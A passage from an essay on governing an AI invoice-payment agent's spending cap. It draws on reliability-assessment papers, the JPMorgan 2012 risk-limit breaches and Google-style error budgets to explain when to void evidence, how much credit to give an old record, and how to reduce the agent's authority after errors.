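A more general reason to keep checking is that the decision to raise the cap may have been a mistake. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that risk estimates should include the chance that the safety assessment itself was wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but 10% have a one-in-100 chance. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the models that should not have been certified.

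The same arithmetic applies to the invoice agent. If the firm is 90% sure that the agent makes 60 errors a year, but there is a 10% chance that the test missed something and the true number is 1,000, the firm should expect 154 errors a year. It can rule out the higher number only by continuing to check the agent's work.

### Changes that void the evidence

Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily void an Agent Reliability Profile if the agent moved into a new domain, lost a critical control, or gained a more consequential class of action or new ways to delegate work to other agents. They would also void it after any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the firm tested. Other changes need only partial retesting, and some have no effect on the claim.

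They also suggest the opposite presumption, that a profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. This is safer when a provider can alter its model without telling customers, because a list of changes doesn't help customers who don't know a change has happened.

For the invoice agent, the rules might look like this.

| Change | What the firm can still use | Limit until it has new evidence |
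|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Part of the old error record | $3,000 per payment |
| New tool or wider credentials | The old error rate, if a rerun of old invoices gives the same results | No use of the new tool or access |
| A new type of invoice | The record for the old types | A person approves every invoice of the new type |
| Loss of the hourly check | The error rate, but not the estimate of how long a fault lasts | Drafts only |

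A change in the mix of invoices is easy to miss because it can happen without anyone changing the agent. If foreign-currency invoices rose from 5% to 15% of the total in the earlier example, the agent's errors would rise from 121 a year to 214.

The firm can make this correction only if it records the type of each invoice and error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study self-driving car software that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. They find that a failure log that omits the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

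### How much the old record is worth

After each change to an agent, part of its earlier record should still count, since discarding it all would waste evidence and relying on all of it would be reckless. Researchers on self-driving cars have the same problem and have worked out how much credit a cautious assessor can give to the earlier record.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts with a system that does not change. If an assessor is 90% confident that the system has no dangerous fault, a period without a mishap justifies about 94% confidence that another period five times as long will also pass without one, whatever the assessor believes about the remaining 10%. Three months without a mishap would therefore cover the next fifteen. If the number of systems in use grew at a constant rate, the same evidence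 would cover only a little over four months, because more systems mean more chances to fail.

Bishop and colleagues find such confidence plausible for very simple safety software but not for complex systems that depend on machine learning. It is therefore plausible for the payment service that enforces the cap, but not for the agent. A single mishap destroys this confidence. The result also no longer holds if the system or its use changes, unless the assessor can show that the change did not reduce safety.

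Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate what happens when the assessor is fairly sure of that. Let φ be the confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε a lower rate that the assessor expects a good system to achieve. Even after an unlimited clean record for the old version, the lowest confidence that the new version meets p after n clean uses of its own is

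φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Before the new version has done anything, n is zero and the formula gives φ. No amount of good experience with the old version can raise the firm's confidence in the new one above its confidence in the change itself.

Suppose the invoice firm wants 95% confidence that severe errors happen on fewer than one payment in 10,000, with φ at 90% and ε at one in 100,000. It would need about 8,300 clean payments from the new version, or two months' work. If it had no old record and only 50% confidence in the new version, it would need about 33,000.

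An extra check that can only block payments meets the strict condition on φ, because it doesn't let the agent make any payment it couldn't make before. A new model version does not meet the condition, because a model that is better on average may still be worse at reading this firm's invoices. Chen treats a model's identity as one of the factors that determine an agent's risk.

Even certainty that the new version is better would not justify carrying over the gamma curve unchanged. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old system's distribution as the starting point for the new one gives optimistic results, because an improvement can turn an obvious fault into a rare one that tests miss. Suppose the old agent had an even chance of being faultless or of making a severe error on one payment in 100.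 A thousand clean payments would practically rule out the fault. If the new version had reduced the fault's error rate to one payment in 1,000, the same test would still leave a 27% chance that the fault was present.

How much credit remains depends on the case. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a self-driving car moves from winter to summer traffic in the same city. A thousand clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds little. The car's software stays the same, so the change is closer to giving an agent a new mix of invoices than to replacing its model.

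A firm can apply this kind of discount by giving each old payment and error less weight. At half weight, eight errors in 12,000 payments count as four in 6,000, which gives an upper bound of 76 errors a year and a cap of about $14,000. At one-eighth weight, they count as one in 1,500, which gives an upper bound of 158 errors a year and a cap of about $4,200. There is no theorem for choosing the right weight for a new language model.

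The firm can replace part of the guess with a test by running both versions on the same 10,000 old invoices and having a person examine only those on which they disagree, perhaps a few dozen. If the new version is right in most of these, a generous weight is reasonable. If it introduces a kind of error that the old version never made, the firm should start again from $3,000.

### JPMorgan's limits in 2012

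*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, repeatedly breached its many risk limits. The office's credit derivatives portfolio breached its limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January, the office exceeded its $95 million value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million.

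At the end of January, a new model developed by an analyst inside the CIO ended the breach by cutting the office's measured value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The positions had not become safer, and the traders kept adding to them. Another risk measure soon estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year. A CIO risk manager dismissed that estimate as garbage, but the eventual loss was almost as large.

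The office had itself built the model that gave it the extra room it wanted under the limit. Whoever benefits from a higher limit should not control how the firm measures what counts toward it. At the invoice firm, the accounts payable department benefits from a higher cap, so the finance department should count the errors, run the simulation and set the alarm levels.

A new method that raises the cap needs the same approval as a request for a higher cap. The firm should run the old and new methods in parallel for a quarter and use the lower cap. If the agent is over a limit, nobody should change the method until the agent is back within it.

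Separation also creates the opposite incentive. If the finance department takes the blame for losses but does not pay for reviews, it will keep the cap too low. The firm should therefore report the cost of reviews beside the losses, so both departments can see what a low cap costs.

### What software teams do when a budget runs out

Software teams have for years used a similar arrangement called an error budget, which is the number of failures a service may have in a given period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out Google's sample rules for an online game. If the game must handle 99.9% of requests correctly and receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. Once the game exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes and releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more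 than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation, and disputes over the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

The freeze works partly because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. It also gives developers who want to release new features a reason to care about reliability. Google Cloud (2018) nevertheless calls a freeze a drastic last resort. The escalation steps it describes start with an automatic alert, followed by a request for the developers' help. They block releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

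When a service uses up its error budget, changes to the service stop but it keeps running. This makes sense for a game, where a failed request does little harm. An invoice agent that kept running would keep losing money, so the firm has to reduce the agent's authority as well as freeze changes to it.

Error counts are also much smaller for agents. If a service averages 1,000 errors in four weeks, its count varies by about 3% through chance, while the count for an agent that averages six varies by about 40%. With a budget set at the agent's average, chance alone would cause a freeze about half the time. With a budget of 12 errors in four weeks, twice the average, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

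If the invoice agent makes 11 errors in a month, someone from the finance department reads them, and the cap doesn't change. If it makes 14, the cap returns to $3,000, and until someone finds the cause, the team may change the agent only to repair it. If an hourly check fails, the connection to the ledger drops or a control is lost, payments are suspended at once and the agent only drafts them.

Losses also reduce what the agent may lose in the rest of the year. Suppose a faulty update and ordinary errors cost $150,000 by the end of April, leaving $100,000 of the $250,000 budget for the next eight months. At 75 errors a year, a cap of about $4,200 would keep the chance of losing more than the remaining $100,000 to 0.1%. If losses reach $250,000, the agent stops making payments until the people who approved that figure decide whether to accept more. The accounts payable manager can ask them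 to accept more but cannot restart the agent alone.
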